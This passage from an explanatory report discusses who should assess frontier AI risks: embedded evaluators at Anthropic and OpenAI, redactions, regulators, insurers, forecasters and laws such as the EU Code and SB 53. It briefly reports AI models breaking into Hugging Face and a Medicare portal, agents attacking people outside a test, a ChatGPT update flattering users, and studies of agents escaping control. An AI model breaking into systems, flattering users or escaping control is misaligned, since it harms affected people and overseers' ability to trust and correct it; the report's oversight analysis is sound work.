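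Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since better algorithms account for most recent progress. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

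Redactions can be lighter than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. The pilot examined whether agents might escape a company's control, and answering that question reveals fewer commercial secrets than studying how a company improves its models.

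### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage when only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't inspect by questioning the model. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, therefore wants embedded assessors, who work inside a company with access close to that of its staff.

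On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees this kind of access, with company equipment and desks. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, describes their access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

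OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The two companies' terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | On-site staff for six weeks |
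| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
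| Other limits on publishing | No company veto | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions of an outside assessment. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve each member of the team. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will also give the committee its complete findings. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

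The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation. The model that broke into the Medicare portal was experimental and still in training. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model that OpenAI never released, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Apollo Research's terms are less restrictive. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) explains that Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but not what it was.

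OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who said the pilots fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators find blind spots. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said the company wanted to "quietly walk back" the promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

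Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part, which is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models' safety, looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

Even evaluators with generous access may be too weak or too close to a company to act as a check on it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with similar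 ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The evidence on METR's independence is more mixed. METR publicly criticised two of Anthropic's reports within six months, which an evaluator beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. But both times it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to use.

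### Governments, panels, insurers, forecasters and the public

Governments can compel a company to hand over evidence, and they know things about hostile states that they can't share with a private evaluator. Britain's AISI has also shown that a state body can build technical skill, since its cyber ranges are among the hardest tests of hacking ability. The main objection is political. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may not welcome bad news about their products, and a new government can change an institute's purpose, as the American shift from safety to growth suggests. State assessors also make mistakes, as when AISI's July test led AI agents to attack people outside the test.

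The best argument for international panels is that a single country's institute has little standing elsewhere. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the UN General Assembly has set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. A small country with no AI institute can use their findings without having to trust an American company or the British government. But these panels mostly summarise published research. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between annual reports. Panels are therefore better suited to questions whose answers change more slowly, such as which methods of assessment work.

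Insurers have a reason to assess risks accurately because they have to pay when they are wrong. A high premium also gives a company a reason to fix a problem before anyone is hurt, without a regulator having to prove anything. But insurers care only about losses they have agreed to cover. If a policy pays at most $10 million, a $10 billion accident costs the insurer no more than a $10 million one. Insurers can also leave the market. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Insurers are useful for assessing invoice fraud and software failures, but nobody has enough capital to insure the worst outcomes.

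Forecasting groups are cheap and quick, and they leave a record that others can score. LEAP and AIRO can also ask the same question repeatedly to see how new information changes the answer. But forecasters don't examine AI systems, so outdated facts can mislead them, as happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study.

The people who might be harmed have the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they sometimes notice harm first. ChatGPT's users noticed within days that an update had made it flatter them, although the update had passed OpenAI's tests. But most people can't judge a safety argument about a model's training, and the public underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did. One remedy is a panel of randomly chosen citizens with time to question specialists. Ireland convened 99 such citizens to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum.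 A similar panel could decide whether a hospital may rely on AI with no paper backup, but someone else would have to estimate the failure rate.

### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI mostly require companies to disclose information. Few require anyone independent to assess it.

| Law or proposal | Duty to disclose | Duty of independent assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed reports to regulators, with public summaries where necessary | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
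| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework and release reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework, with incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Federal bills pending in December 2026 | Varies | Government-run evaluations |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those large enough to affect society as a whole. The Code of Practice explains how a company can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it complies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

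The code comes closer than the American state laws to requiring a search for unlisted risks. It names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios showing how each might arise. They must then model the risks and estimate their likelihood and severity.

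A company that signs the code must also divide each risk into tiers and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. These forecasts could be among the most valuable evidence available, because the people making them know what they are training. But companies send them to the EU's AI Office and need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so outsiders may never be able to check how accurate the forecasts were.

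The code requires independent outside evaluators too, unless a company's model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while so few groups have the skills. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how much outsiders were involved. A company that involved no outsiders can comply by saying so. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement. Developers must also regularly send the state's emergency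 services office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, a stage that pre-release tests miss.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to publish reports when it released them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower.

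New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but gives companies less time to report incidents. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. That office could eventually develop the expertise to question what companies file.

Three major proposals in Congress would go further. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, giving them the authority that METR lacks. Most of its measures would take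 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would not apply until mid-2028.

Anthropic and other American companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI claims that its pilots fulfil its commitments under the accord. The dispute over "employee-like access" suggests that a pledge leaves much room for interpretation when no law defines its terms.

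### Dividing the work

An assessment involves four jobs: producing facts, judging what they mean, projecting them forward and deciding how much risk is acceptable. Companies have often done all four. Existing arrangements and proposals divide the jobs differently.

| Arrangement | Produces facts | Judges them | Projects forward | Decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Company | Company | Company | Company |
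| Company report with outside review | Company | Company, then evaluator | Company | Company |
| Embedded assessors | Company and evaluator | Both | Mostly company | Company |
| Approval before release | Company and government | Government | Left open | Government |

There is a strong case for letting outsiders gather their own facts as well as review the company's. Suppose a company overlooks 20 percent of the serious hazards in its systems, and an outside team would overlook 30 percent. If they search separately and their blind spots are unrelated, together they miss only 6 percent. If the outsiders only check the hazards the company listed, they may correct some mistakes, but 20 percent are still missed. Real blind spots overlap, so a separate search would help less than this example suggests.

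Cotra, who works at METR, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outsiders should investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists with no stake in AI companies could join the debate, and readers could tell whether an evaluator was careful or just friendly to the company. METR's November findings only partly meet this standard, because readers can see the conclusions but not most of the evidence.

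There is less evidence about who should judge the facts, but it supports the same conclusion. METR, an outside reviewer with access to private material, found in both of its reviews that Anthropic had interpreted weak or borderline evidence in its own favour. Two reviews of one company can't show how often this happens, but they do show that a reviewer needs the private version, because "not yet by a factor of 2" looks unremarkable to someone who doesn't know how close the estimate was.

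Forecasting should probably be left to a separate group with better information. Outside forecasters have a scored record, but they often work from information that is months old. Company staff know what is coming, though they have products to sell and usually keep their forecasts private. An assessor embedded in a company could give outside forecasters a few figures, such as the capability score of its best internal model, after a delay long enough to protect the company's secrets. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI later released data on how well its models had predicted text over time, so companies can evidently publish some information of this kind. Nobody has tested whether such figures would improve five-year forecasts, but they would have helped forecasters in spring 2026, who were making predictions for the end of the year while stronger models already existed.

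Who should decide what risk is acceptable depends on values, as did the Delphi experts' disagreement about responsibility, so no experiment can settle it. A company that sets its own threshold and also decides whether it has crossed it is judging its own case, and the people exposed to the risk have no say. A legislature, or a regulator answerable to one, could set the limit, and a citizens' panel could advise it on questions that are mainly about values. The company would still make the first decision in an emergency, because it can stop a model within minutes.

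The division of work most consistent with this evidence is for companies and embedded assessors to produce the facts, an evaluator the company can't dismiss to judge them, forecasters to project them forward, and a public body to set the limit. It follows the same principle as keeping scenario writers separate from underwriters. The support is much stronger for the first two jobs than for forecasting and setting the limit, where no one has compared alternatives.

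Such a division also needs more assessors than now exist. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, is partnering with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR's methods miss something, these companies and regulators may all miss it too. A regulator could guard against this by paying a second group to repeat a sample of METR's work from the same raw data, which would also train people for the next assessment.
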